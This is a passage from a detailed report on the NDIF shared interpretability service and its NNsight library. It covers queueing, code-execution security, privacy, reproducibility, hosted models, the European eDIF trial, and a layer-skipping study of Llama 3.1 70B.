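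The announcement also criticises NNsight's "intervention graph approach" as hard to debug. That description is out of date, since the library dropped the graph long before version 0.6.3. But NNsight may still be hard to debug in vLLM mode, where mistakes occur in code that runs deep inside another program.

### Which engine NDIF runs

The benchmark left out remote execution, so it provides little evidence of how fast NDIF is. How far its results apply to NDIF depends on which engine the service uses. A command in NDIF's published server software lists the main components as NDIF's own code, NNsight, PyTorch, Transformers and Ray, but not vLLM. This suggests that the public service runs its models through Transformers. However, NDIF could still run vLLM for some models with additional software, and the library's support for vLLM makes that easier.

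If NDIF relies on Transformers, its users can run almost any experiment but generate long answers slowly, and a job that produces thousands of answers occupies the model for much longer than it would on vLLM. vLLM would also provide the shared forward passes that NDIF's team planned from the start. But vLLM has no backward pass, so researchers could not get gradients from it. NDIF would have to keep a second copy of each model in Transformers for attribution patching and training adapters, and for the largest models that would take hundreds of gigabytes more GPU memory.

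## Queues, security and privacy on shared servers

Users take turns on a model unless their requests share a forward pass. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe one shared copy of each model on its own set of GPUs, so in effect each model has its own queue. Someone using Llama 3.1 8B waits only for earlier requests to that model, not for jobs on Llama 3.1 70B. Heithoff and colleagues report that requests ran first in, first out on eDIF, the European Deep Inference Fabric, which is their separate installation of the NDIF software at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany.

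This order does not depend on how long a job runs. NDIF's frequently asked questions (FAQ), its sign-up page and the server's development guide (*National Deep Inference Fabric*) give no maximum running time, size limit or rule for jobs that overrun. Anyone planning a session of several hours should ask the team first.

Time limits matter more now than they did in the first design, where a server could examine an intervention graph and estimate how much computation it needed before running it. In ordinary Python, a loop that runs until a training error falls may never end, and nobody else can use the model while it runs.

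### One long session and twenty short requests

Suppose a training session occupies a model for ten minutes. Moments after it starts, 20 other researchers each send a request that takes half a second. The requests need ten seconds of computing in total, but each researcher waits about ten minutes because the session has to finish first.

The owner of the session could instead send it as 60 ten-second pieces, each sent only after the previous one returns. The short requests would then run after the first piece. Based on tests of the first design, each new piece adds about 0.4 seconds of network delay, and the partly trained parameters also have to travel to the researcher and back. The table assumes a 60 MB per second connection and uses the two training examples from the ICLR paper, the 262 KB adapter and the probe at its correct size of 1.07 GB.

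| Training job | Average wait for a short request | Training ends after |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 10 minutes 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 60 pieces, adapter | 15 seconds | 10.5 minutes |
| 60 pieces, probe | 15 seconds | 46 minutes |

Splitting the adapter's training delays its owner by half a minute and saves the other 20 people more than three hours of waiting in total. Splitting the probe's training is much less worthwhile, because moving the probe back and forth takes longer than training it.

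Bundling many runs into one session finishes them sooner but makes other users wait longer. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 patching runs of half a second each, and five other people are continuously sending requests of the same length. If the researcher sends the runs one at a time, each waits behind five other requests, and all 1,000 take about 50 minutes. Sent as one session, they take under nine minutes, but everyone behind them has to wait until the session ends. Sending all 1,000 as background jobs at once has much the same effect, unless the server limits how many requests one person can have in the queue.

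A first-in, first-out queue therefore favors the people who send the largest jobs. A fairer queue would rotate between users or cap how long a job can hold the model before others get a turn. Heithoff and colleagues plan fair-use rules for eDIF and suggest reserved time slots or a GPU quota for each user. A quota stops one group from taking most of a month's capacity, but a ten-minute session within a user's quota still blocks the queue for ten minutes. Reserved slots make waiting predictable, but the GPUs sit idle if the researcher isn't ready.

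eDIF's busiest day had just over 700 requests, or about one every two minutes if they had arrived evenly. That is a light load unless many of the jobs are long.

### Loading and removing models

A request may also have to wait for its model to load. NDIF offers to deploy models on demand, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved during its training). A copy of NDIF's home page on another domain labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 "warm". The page doesn't define these labels, but presumably a hot model is already in GPU memory and a warm one is on nearby storage.

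The hardware on the same page makes this reading plausible. It lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. The H200 machine has

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB of memory in 16-bit format. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take 671 GB at 8 bits each, the precision in which DeepSeek released most of them. The H200 machine can hold either model but not both, which would need 1,481 GB. An A40 machine has 192 GB, enough for Llama 3.1 70B, which takes 140 GB.

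If NDIF runs both very large models on the H200s, loading one means removing the other. At the loading speed measured for the 70B model, Llama 3.1 405B would take about four minutes to load. Two groups alternating between these models would spend much of the day waiting, so the server needs a rule for how long a model stays loaded after its last request. The home page doesn't state one.

eDIF had a related problem with small models, because two models could not share a GPU. GPT-2's parameters take about a quarter of a gigabyte, yet it occupied a whole 48 GB card. The three main models together used all eight GPUs, with 384 GB of memory, for about 157 GB of parameters at 16 bits. Some of the remaining memory was useful for activations, but no other model could use what was left over. The operators also had to find the right number of GPUs for each model by trial and error.

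NDIF has reserved access to a model at least once. In December 2024, it invited researchers to apply for a pilot in which they would test the system in return for free use of Llama 3.1 405B. The current sign-up page describes all hosted models as open for public use and mentions no priority for teaching, deadlines or particular projects.

### Sharing one forward pass

NDIF's team planned a form of parallel co-tenancy in which each request would get its own slice of a shared batch. The software would have to translate the row numbers in each researcher's code into rows of that batch, as NNsight already does for separate invokes within one experiment. When requests come from different researchers, the server would also have to keep each request within its slice, because a mistake would show one researcher another's activations or change the wrong researcher's results.

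When experiments share a forward pass, they all wait for the slowest code in the batch. If one person's experiment spends five seconds on a calculation at layer 10, the others wait for it to finish. An experiment that needs only six layers can't end the pass early if others need the later layers, and one that runs out of memory can crash the whole batch. A scheduler would therefore work best if it combined short, similar requests and ran training sessions separately.

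There is little sign that NDIF has deployed a way to combine different users' requests, so users will probably have to wait their turn. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) includes "parallelized requests" in a diagram of the system, but that memo set out plans. The FAQ describes users as sharing preloaded models "simultaneously", which could also mean that they take turns with a model that stays in memory. NDIF's announcements of NNsight 0.4 and 0.5 list new features for writing experiments but none that combines different users' requests.

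### What keeps one experiment from changing another

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that sharing a model is safe because an intervention leaves it unchanged. This is true of interventions on activations, since each request computes new activations from the same parameters.

Parameters need more protection because they stay in memory from one request to the next. According to the paper, users can't access them directly and work on a copy instead. The server can hardly copy all 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B for each experiment, so it presumably copies only the parts that an experiment uses. These can still be large. A single `down_proj` matrix in that model takes

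53,248 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.7 GB

The 100-user load test measured only response times, so it doesn't show whether one user could alter another's results. Real use of eDIF provides a little evidence. Heithoff and colleagues report occasional crashes when a model was spread over several GPUs, which they attribute to access to shared parameters such as weights and biases. A crash interrupts work but doesn't produce false results, so these reports don't contradict the paper's claim, though they do suggest that parameters were a weak point in the software.

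According to the paper, NDIF also relies on Hugging Face to keep out people whom a model's developer has not approved, because NNsight has to download the model's configuration from there before it can send a request. This check runs on the user's own computer, so someone could avoid it by writing a program that contacts the server without NNsight, unless the server also checks.

### Running source code from strangers

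The intervention graph also protected the server. The server ran only operations it recognised, mostly tensor calculations, so a graph could not read a password file or open a network connection. It could still use up the server's memory by requesting a tensor with a trillion numbers.

NNsight now sends Python source instead of a graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argued that Anthropic's Garçon was unsafe to share, and by the same argument the new NNsight is unsafe too unless other measures replace the protection that the graph gave.

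One such measure is a list of permitted modules. The server lets an experiment import modules such as PyTorch and Python's mathematics library, and refuses those that start other programs or connect to the internet. This prevents accidents and simple attacks, but a permitted module can still do forbidden things. PyTorch's `torch.load` and `torch.save` read and write files, so the server has to restrict individual functions as well as whole modules. Python also offers many indirect routes from one object to another, and closing all of them is difficult.

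Process isolation runs the experiment in a process or container where the operating system limits access to files, the network and memory. Even code that gets past the list of modules can then steal or damage little. How much this protects other users depends on where the boundary lies. In NNsight's standard mode, the researcher's code runs in a thread in the model's process and shares the model's memory. A container around both protects the rest of the machine and the models in other containers, but it doesn't stop the code from making changes in the model's process that remain for the next user.

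Restarting that process after every experiment would clear such changes, but the server would have to reload the model each time, losing the main advantage of preloading it. The server could instead run each experiment in its own process and pass it only the activations it requests. That is safer but requires more communication at every layer.

NDIF's development guide doesn't list permitted modules or describe what the server's Docker containers may access. Outsiders can inspect the server code, which has an open MIT licence, but NDIF configures its production machines separately, so they can't tell from the code alone how strict the live service is. Containers can also create risks. Heithoff and colleagues could not use Docker on a university cluster in Erlangen because of the danger of giving users root permissions, which allow full control of a machine. They had to move the core services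 to Apptainer, a container system that doesn't need root permissions.

### Keeping a model from leaking out

A company would want protection against theft of the parameters before letting an outside service host a closed model. Bau proposes limiting how much data can leave the server, so that even all the service's users together would need many months or years to copy a very large model. The limit works regardless of a user's code or intentions, because it depends only on the number of bytes leaving the server.

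It would also restrict legitimate work. To make copying the 810 GB of a model like Llama 3.1 405B take 30 days, the server would have to limit all users together to

810 GB ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 0.31 MB per second

At that speed, downloading one layer's activations for a novel-length text, about 3.3 GB, would take nearly three hours even if nobody else was downloading anything. A thief who reduced the parameters to 4 bits each could download them all in only about eight days. Bau expects researchers to manage with very small downloads, which would rule out building large local collections of activations.

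### What the operators can see

NDIF has to read a prompt to run it. The server receives the prompt, the researcher's code and the contents of any helper file the researcher has registered, and it produces the results and any printed text. Encrypting the connection hides this data from outsiders on the network, but not from whoever runs the server. NDIF creates accounts through CILogin, a service that lets people sign in with their university identity, so the operators can probably connect a request to a named person.

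The server also has to keep the results of a background job until the researcher collects them, perhaps the next day. The FAQ, the sign-up page and the development guide don't give a retention period, list what the service logs, identify who on the team can read requests, or include terms of use.

eDIF's software shows what an operator of such a service can record. The Ansbach team used Loki to collect logs, Prometheus for measurements of the running system and InfluxDB to keep measurements over the long term. Loki indexes logs by labels and not by their full text, which makes a prompt harder to search for but doesn't prevent the log from containing it. Heithoff and colleagues do not specify whether prompts appeared in the logs, and they plan to use usage logs to help researchers with problems.

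Saved activations can expose a prompt even after its text is deleted. An open-weight model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers from a public table, so anyone with a saved copy of those lists can look them up and recover the text. Activations from later layers are harder to read, but they can still contain a lot of information about the input.

Without a published retention policy, the safest course is to send only text that could be made public. Medical records, student work, private messages, interview transcripts and unpublished test questions that would lose their value if leaked should stay on machines approved for them. Passwords and access keys are easy to send by mistake, because a registered helper file is sent in full. Workbench, the browser tool that NDIF opened for public testing in October 2025, also sends users' prompts to the service, so it calls for the same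 caution. A researcher with sensitive data can develop a method on NDIF with invented examples, then apply it to the real data on a local model.

Bau recognises that companies building on a model may have a similar concern about showing their training data to the model's developer, who could be a competitor. He proposes a neutral host with no product of its own, at first the NSF-funded service. Neutrality removes a motive to misuse the data, but users would still need to know who can read it and when the host deletes it.

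European researchers also have legal duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. A university that sends personal data to another organisation for processing generally needs a contract saying what that organisation may do with it. Sending the data to the United States also requires a legal basis for the transfer. Researchers in the EU can avoid that transfer by using a server in Ansbach, but their university still needs the contract.

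Heithoff and colleagues plan to bring eDIF's data handling and usage tracking into line with GDPR as the platform grows. They also plan to add token-based authorisation, user roles and enforced quotas. They list all of this as future work, so the 2025 trial does not show that eDIF already complies with GDPR. Enforcing quotas would require eDIF to keep more records, but these need to include only the user, the time and the amount of computing, not the prompt.

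### Running the same experiment again

Shared hosting removes a common source of disagreement between laboratories. Two groups that use the same NDIF model at the same time have the same parameters, numerical format and server software. If their results differ, they can look for the cause in their own code.

Updates to the service can make it harder to repeat earlier work. In February 2025, NDIF moved its hosted models to NNsight 0.4, and users had to update the library before they could run remote experiments again. Researchers could no longer rerun a paper's original code on the service with the older version it was written for. On a local machine, that version would still have worked.

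The model may also no longer be available. eDIF's operators replaced some models during their trial as researchers' needs changed. Bau presents automatic model updates as a safety benefit, because a host could replace a model quickly after someone finds a new risk. But these updates make experiments harder to reproduce unless researchers can still use the old version. Deployment on demand helps if users can request the exact version of the parameters that a paper used.

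Even with identical parameters, results can differ slightly because computers round numbers. Meta released Llama 3.1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. If a computer adds 256, 1 and 1 in this format and rounds after every step, the order matters:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, 257 rounds to 256 twice because the format can't represent it. GPUs usually add in a more precise format and round at the end, so real differences are much smaller. But changing the batch size or the number of GPUs a model is split across can change the order of addition. Parallel co-tenancy would add another source of variation, because the batch size would depend on who else was using the model.

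Such differences hardly affect an average over hundreds of patches. They matter more when two tokens have nearly equal scores, since a tiny change can reverse their order, which may then change every later token in a long answer. Storing parameters in 8 or 4 bits causes larger differences. Heithoff and colleagues plan to measure how this compression and splitting models across GPUs affect interpretability results.

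Researchers can prepare for this by recording the exact model version, its numerical format, the software versions and the date. They can also save the scores for a few fixed prompts, then rerun those prompts before a replication to check whether the service still produces the same numbers. A stronger check is to repeat the experiment on another installation. eDIF kept its software compatible with NDIF, so the same code can run on different hardware under different operators, provided both services host the model.

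## Models offered, who may use them, and how much they are used

In late 2024, NDIF opened Llama 3.1 405B to outside testers through a pilot, and accepted applications until 31 December. It has changed its hosted models several times since then.

The next models were open to all researchers without a special application. On 20 February 2025, NDIF announced that it was hosting DeepSeek-R1 in two sizes, 8B and 70B. The occasion was ARBOR, a collaboration between several laboratories on reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier.

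In September 2025, NDIF announced that a future release would let users load any model from Hugging Face. It invited applications for a "hot-swapping" pilot, aimed at people who wanted a wider choice of models or copies of models saved during training. By April 2026, NDIF was advertising deployment on demand as a regular feature.

The table lists the models that NDIF has named publicly, with the date of the announcement or of the website's list.

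| Date | Model | Parameters | Type | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Base or chat not specified | Pilot, by application |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 8 billion | Reasoning | Open to researchers with a key |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 70B | 70 billion | Reasoning | Open to researchers with a key |
| April 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Base or chat not specified | Remote; loading status not given |
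| April 2026 | gpt-oss-20B | 20 billion | Reasoning | Remote; loading status not given |
| April 2026 | GPT-J | 6 billion | Base | Remote; loading status not given |
| April 2026 | FLUX.1-Schnell | 12 billion | Image generator | Remote; loading status not given |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Base | "Hot", presumably always loaded |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Base | "Hot", presumably always loaded |
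| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Base | "Warm", presumably loaded on request |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Reasoning | "Warm", presumably loaded on request |

The April and June lists have four models each and are probably selections, since NDIF refers users to a status page for the full list. So gpt-oss-20B, for example, may still have been available in June. The April list also gives GPT-J's size as 8 billion parameters, but the model has about 6 billion, as its full name, gpt-j-6b, indicates.

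### Base models, reasoning models and images

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers train it further to make a chat version, which answers questions and follows instructions. The three Llama models on the June list are base models. NDIF gives their exact Hugging Face names, which lack the "Instruct" that Meta adds to the names of its chat versions.

Base models suit experiments like the one with the Colosseum and the Louvre, where the model only has to complete a sentence. They are poor for studying how a model refuses a harmful request, since they haven't been trained to refuse. A researcher studying refusal would need to have the Instruct version loaded on demand. *Remote Execution*, a guide to lmprobe, an outside tool for training probes, uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in its NDIF example. But it warns that lmprobe's remote functions are not fully tested, so the example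 is weak evidence that NDIF hosts that version.

The two DeepSeek models from February 2025 are Llama models that DeepSeek trained on text generated by R1, so they reason in R1's style but have Llama's layers. The June list includes the original R1, which has a different design.

R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. According to Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, only 37 billion of R1's 671 billion parameters are active at a time:

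37 ÷ 671 ≈ 5.5%

The server still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token may need different ones. R1 is the largest model available to NDIF's users by total size. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so it uses about 11 times as many parameters per token as R1.

In a reminder about its 2024 pilot on 27 December, NDIF called Llama 3.1 405B the world's largest open-source model. It was the largest of the well-known dense models, but the day before, DeepSeek had released V3, the 671-billion-parameter model from which it later made R1.

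Mixture-of-experts models also complicate experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three neurons that turn "truth" into "lie" have a value for every token, but in R1, a neuron inside an expert has a value only for the tokens that the router sends to that expert. If the router sends "Colosseum" and "Louvre" to different experts, a researcher who wants to patch such a neuron from the first word to the second has no matching value to replace. The researcher can instead patch the output of the whole layer or change the router's choice, but these are different experiments.

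FLUX.1-Schnell, on the April list, makes images from text. NDIF had published its first tutorial on image models in May 2025. No model on either list accepts images as input, so studying how a model reads a chart or photograph would also depend on deployment on demand.

Memory limits which models NDIF can deploy this way. The H200 machine can hold the 16-bit weights of a model with up to 564 billion parameters, not counting memory for activations. Larger models, such as R1, have to be stored in a more compact format.

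### Keys, countries and licences

To use the service, a researcher installs NNsight with one command and registers for a free key. NDIF also provides an introductory Google Colab notebook, so a beginner can send a first experiment from a browser without installing anything. Workbench, NDIF's browser tool, requires no code.

NDIF is free for research use. It asks users to cite its ICLR paper and to send an email about any work they publish using the library or the service.

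The rules for users outside the United States are less clear. NDIF's FAQ reserves its computing resources for people in education and research "with a U.S. affiliation or collaborator" who create an account through CILogin. A doctoral student in Nairobi could therefore use the servers for a project with a co-author in Chicago, but not for a solo project. The FAQ describes this arrangement in the future tense, so it may predate the service's opening.

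The sign-up page describes all hosted models as open for public use, and the February 2025 announcement invited all researchers. But according to lmprobe, NDIF restricts access to people based in the United States, which would exclude the student in Nairobi even with the co-author.

The FAQ is the most specific of NDIF's own statements, so researchers outside the US should assume they need an American collaborator unless the team tells them otherwise. Signing in through CILogin would not enforce this rule, because CILogin also accepts identities from universities in other countries. If NDIF enforces it, the rule favours researchers who already have contacts at American universities. The rule covers NDIF's servers but not NNsight.

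An NDIF key alone is not enough to use some models. Meta requires people to log in to Hugging Face, provide some personal details and accept its licence before they can download files for the Llama 3.1 models. These files include the configuration file, which NNsight needs even for a remote experiment.

Someone new to NDIF who wants to use Llama 3.1 70B therefore has to:

1. Request access on the model's Hugging Face page and wait for approval.
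2. Create a Hugging Face access token and store it on the laptop.
3. Register for an NDIF key and give it to NNsight.
4. Run the experiment with `remote=True`.

If the user skips the first two steps, the script fails before it sends anything to NDIF. The error comes from Hugging Face, but a beginner may think the NDIF key is the problem.

DeepSeek doesn't require approval for R1 or for the smaller models it made from Llama. A researcher waiting for Meta's approval could therefore start with DeepSeek's version of the 70B model, although its further training makes it a different model. Workbench users probably don't need their own approval, since a server prepares the experiment for them.

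### What the usage figures count

NDIF has published several figures about its reach, but none for how many people use its servers, how many requests they send or how many GPU hours they use. The figures in the table come from NDIF's websites in April and June 2026.

| Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GPUs | June 2026 | Capacity: 8 H200s and 24 A40s |
| More than 110 papers | June 2026 | Published research with NNsight or NDIF |
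| More than 850 GitHub stars | June 2026 | People who marked the NNsight code as a favourite |
| More than 1,200 Discord members | June 2026 | People who joined the online chat |
| More than 100 universities and laboratories | April 2026 | Not defined |
| More than 1,000 research citations | April 2026 | Not defined |

The number of papers is the most informative measure of use, but it combines papers that used the library with papers that used the service. NDIF does not give a separate number for papers that needed the shared servers.

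The citation count is an even weaker measure of use. If it counts citations of those 110 papers, each paper has about nine on average, and the figure measures attention to the research. If it counts citations of the ICLR paper, many may come from authors who mention NNsight as related work and have never run it. The 100 universities and laboratories could be the employers of people with keys, or of authors who used the library locally.

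Stars and chat members show that people are interested in the library, but not how much they use the remote service. A star takes one click, and someone can join the chat to ask about an error in a script they run locally.

NDIF has also put considerable effort into teaching. In 2025 it started a series of tutorials that reproduce results from recent papers, a YouTube channel with research talks, and a summer fellowship for student engineers. That August it demonstrated its tools at a workshop at Northeastern with more than 200 attendees. It does not report how many university courses use the service or how many people ran their own experiments after a tutorial.

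The number of keys that sent at least one successful request each month, and the split of GPU hours between models, would settle much of the uncertainty about NDIF's use. The split matters because heavy use of Llama 3.1 8B would mean that NDIF helps people without a GPU, whereas heavy use of the 405B model would show that researchers need a machine few universities can provide. NDIF could probably produce both figures from its records, since every remote request includes a key and specifies a model.

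### The European trial

The best published data on how researchers use this software come from eDIF, the much smaller European installation. Heithoff and colleagues ran it as a trial from 12 May to 25 June 2025, as part of a master's programme at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences. They wanted to know whether a service like NDIF could work under European conditions and whether researchers would find it useful.

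The team recruited by email and on Discord, and 29 researchers applied. It chose 16, from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. It looked for people with experience in interpretability, a need for heavy computation and a project that would run on the available hardware. The users were therefore unusually well prepared, and the results may be a poor guide to how a newcomer would manage.

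The main server had eight Nvidia RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each. The team had picked cards with a lot of memory partly so that several models could share one, but the software did not allow this. Three models were available for most of the trial:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.03 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 5 |

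Participants began with tutorial notebooks. One covered how to connect to the server, and two others contained sample projects, on gender bias in a model's answers and on neurons related to what the team called a protective instinct. Participants then ran their own experiments, most often using activation patching and the logit lens, which scores the vocabulary from a middle layer's activations. Some also trained probes or studied circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together.

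Requests were sparse in mid-May and passed 700 a day in the last week. Heithoff and colleagues interpret the rise as growing familiarity with the platform. That may be right, but requests are a poor measure of how many people are active. A researcher who patches ten tokens at each of the 70B model's 80 layers, with a separate request for each patch, sends 800 requests in an afternoon.

Most requests succeeded, but there were freezes and isolated errors, particularly under high load. Heithoff and colleagues consider the error rate acceptable for a pilot at a small university, but they do not give it as a percentage. In their abstract they describe performance as stable throughout, which is generous given the freezes and errors.

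Slow downloads were another common complaint. Some took up to 30 minutes. At 10 MB per second, an illustrative speed, a download of that length would be

1,800 seconds × 10 MB per second = 18 GB

That is the output of every layer of the 8B model for about 69,000 tokens of text. Participants asked for compressed results, and for a way to select the strongest activations and train a probe on them in a single job. The second request would help more, because the server could then return a small probe instead of the activations. Participants also wanted automatic retries after a lost connection and a way to switch models during a session.

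### How much the survey can support

Participants rated onboarding and ease of use 4.2 out of 5 and the framework's intuitiveness 4.0. About half estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, 33% estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. All participants wanted to keep their access.

Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback, but they do not say how many. The survey probably had six respondents, judging by the percentages they report. They say that 83.3% of respondents had at least partly integrated the platform into their research. With no more than 16 people, only 5 out of 6 or 10 out of 12 gives that percentage. Six also fits the time savings exactly, with three people in the first group, two in the second and one in the third.

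If so, the positive results describe only the six people who were interested enough to answer, and the other ten may have been less satisfied or just busy. Five respondents made some use of eDIF in their research, which is 83.3% of those who answered but only 31% of the 16 participants. The true share is between 31% and 94%, depending on how many of the ten who didn't answer also used it in their research.

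The time savings are also hard to interpret because they are estimates from memory, and a 20% saving means something different to a person with their own GPU than to one who would have waited a week for a cluster. A small survey is better at finding problems than at measuring benefits, since even one careful user's report of a half-hour download can reveal a problem the operators can fix.

The models that participants used raise a more serious doubt about whether the service is needed. The team selected participants who needed heavy computation, but these participants mainly used GPT-2 and the 8B model, and only occasionally the 70B one. GPT-2 small runs on almost any laptop, and the 8B model fits on a good consumer graphics card. Most requests for models were for newer compact ones, such as Qwen and Gemma 3, although some participants also wanted larger models.

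NDIF recommends developing a method on a small model first, and the six-week trial may have ended before many projects were ready for the 70B model. A preloaded small model is also convenient, as Anthropic's researchers found with Garçon. But convenience is a weaker argument for public funding than access to a model that researchers could not otherwise run, and the trial provides only a little evidence of such access.

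The trial also took place before the full release of NNsight 0.5, so some of the complaints about errors and about combining several steps may have more to do with the old intervention graph than with the idea of a shared server.

### Why a supercomputer was a poor fit

Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the software on a cluster that Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen provided without a formal agreement. The cluster had eight AMD Instinct MI300X GPUs with 192 GB each, or 1,536 GB in total, four times the memory of the server in Ansbach. The team could use it to test Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, far larger than any model on the main server.

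The first difficulty was that the cluster did not allow Docker, which NDIF uses to build the containers for its services, start them in the right order and connect them over a private network. Apptainer, the permitted alternative, lacks many of Docker's functions for running several services together, so the team had to rewrite the setup by hand with shell scripts. They moved only the parts needed to receive requests and run models, and left out the monitoring tools.

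Time limits were a more basic problem. A job on a supercomputer loses its GPUs after a fixed period, but NDIF has to keep its models loaded all the time. If the cluster ends the job after, say, 24 hours, the model disappears from memory and the address of the service may change. The operators then have to queue for another slot, restart the services and reload the model, while users wait or get errors.

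A university could solve this by permanently reserving some GPUs for the service. That is mainly an administrative decision, and it would take those GPUs away from the cluster's other users.

Moving from Nvidia to AMD was easier. Nvidia's GPUs run programs through a software layer called CUDA, and AMD's equivalent is ROCm. PyTorch works with both, so most of the model code needed no change. For communication between GPUs, the team replaced Nvidia's NCCL library with AMD's RCCL. The containers took more work because their builds assumed CUDA, and in some cases the team had to change code in existing libraries.

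The software ran on AMD hardware in these tests, which matters because Heithoff and colleagues consider some AMD GPUs competitive with Nvidia's H100 and H200 on price and performance. The team ran out of time for a full deployment, so it did not test how well the software would serve many users on that hardware.

### eDIF since the trial

At the end of the trial, the partner institutions agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected pilot users. The team was also negotiating with Heilbronn University for access to H200 GPUs, looking for funding, and applying for a grant to develop tools that require little or no programming.

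Most of the news from 2026 is about those tools. In June, the University of Würzburg's AI and Robot Law Research Centre announced a new student project with eDIF. According to its *Research project* (2026), the Ansbach students were developing a prototype that lets specialists in other fields examine the concepts a model uses in a decision. They were looking for testers without technical knowledge and planned a scientific publication.

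Ansbach University of Applied Sciences plans to run a longer project, *No-Code/Low-Code Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Models*, from January 2027 to the end of 2030, with funding from Germany's federal research ministry. Its partners are Heilbronn and Northeastern, and the plan includes a web platform for people in fields such as law, psychology and ethics. The project description does not mention eDIF by name, but its aims match those of the 2025 grant application.

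The shared GPU service shows less sign of growth. The publication list at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences includes several 2026 papers by group members, but the only one about eDIF is the report on the 2025 trial, which the list does not mark as peer-reviewed. The 2026 announcements mention neither the H200 expansion nor new research users, so it is unclear whether European researchers outside the original pilot can run experiments on eDIF's servers.

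## Published research that ran on the service

A paper counts as research that ran on NDIF only if its methods, appendices or acknowledgements report that some of its experiments used NDIF's servers. Running NNsight on a local machine doesn't count. A citation isn't enough, because researchers cite the same ICLR paper for both NNsight and NDIF. Thanking NSF for the NDIF award isn't enough either, since the award can support a researcher whose experiments ran elsewhere.

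NDIF's citation page lists 32 papers under the heading "Research Using NDIF" and names ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP among the conferences. In June 2026, NDIF claimed 110 papers for the library and the service together. The list of 32 may be older or use stricter criteria. Some of the 32 papers may have used only the library, since NDIF asks for reports of that work too. *NDIF*, a conference abstract from Northeastern, credits research on the service with insights into multilingual concepts, theory of mind and sentence processing, but names no papers.

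Both papers checked against the test pass it. They first appeared in May 2025, when NNsight still turned experiments into intervention graphs, and one comes from a group outside Northeastern. Both study models with at least 70 billion parameters, for which a shared server is most useful, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the 32 would pass.

### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Models with more layers tend to score better on benchmarks. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deeper models use the additional layers to solve problems in more steps, with each layer building on the results of earlier ones, or spread the same work over more layers.

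The three researchers, all at Stanford University, ran most of their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B through NDIF. Their usual input was ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems.

Each of the model's 80 layers adds its output to the residual stream. If h(l) is the residual stream that enters layer l, the layer's contribution is

c(l) = h(l + 1) − h(l)

To skip a layer, the researchers passed its input on unchanged, so that it contributed nothing. They then measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

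relative change = size of [c(l) − c'(l)] ÷ size of c(l)

Here c'(l) is the later layer's contribution after the skip. Suppose a layer contributes only two numbers, 3 and 4, so its contribution has a size of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If skipping an earlier layer turns the numbers into 3 and 3, the difference has a size of 1, and the relative change is 1/5 = 0.2. The researchers recorded the largest change across all tokens and all ten problems.

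Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected the layers after it. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less but changed the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore contribute to the predictions, but mostly independently of each other.

In a second version of the test, the researchers checked whether the late layers compute intermediate results, such as a subtotal, that the model uses again a few words later. They skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens after that point. If the layer computed results for later use, skipping it should disturb those later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no such effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

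Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mainly adjusts the scores for the next token. The logit lens supports this, because from about the middle of the model, the words that would score highest at each layer start to resemble the model's final choices.

They also tested whether harder problems use deeper layers, with an average they call the depth score:

depth score = Σ (layer number × importance) ÷ Σ importance

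If layers 10 and 30 matter equally and no others matter, the score is 20. If layer 30 matters three times as much as layer 10, the score rises to 25. With 20 examples at each level of difficulty, the score didn't rise for harder competition maths problems. It also didn't rise for questions that required combining more facts.

Recording the largest change makes the main result more convincing, because a strong effect in any one of the ten problems would have shown up. But ten school maths problems are a narrow sample, and a late layer might matter only for other kinds of input. Skipping one layer at a time can also miss a computation that a neighbouring layer can perform instead. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model solves multi-step problems if it doesn't use more depth for them.

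The appendix reports the same tests on other models. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show the same pattern as the 70B model, and two of the three models tested from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family show a weaker version of it. In the largest of the three, Qwen 3 32B, the early layers instead seem to work independently, and the model starts to combine information from earlier tokens only around layer 40.

The most direct test of whether deeper models spread the same computation over more layers did not use NDIF. The researchers trained a linear map for every pair of layers to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. This is the pattern we would expect if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. But the result comes from a single pair of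 models, which the researchers chose partly because both fit on one GPU.

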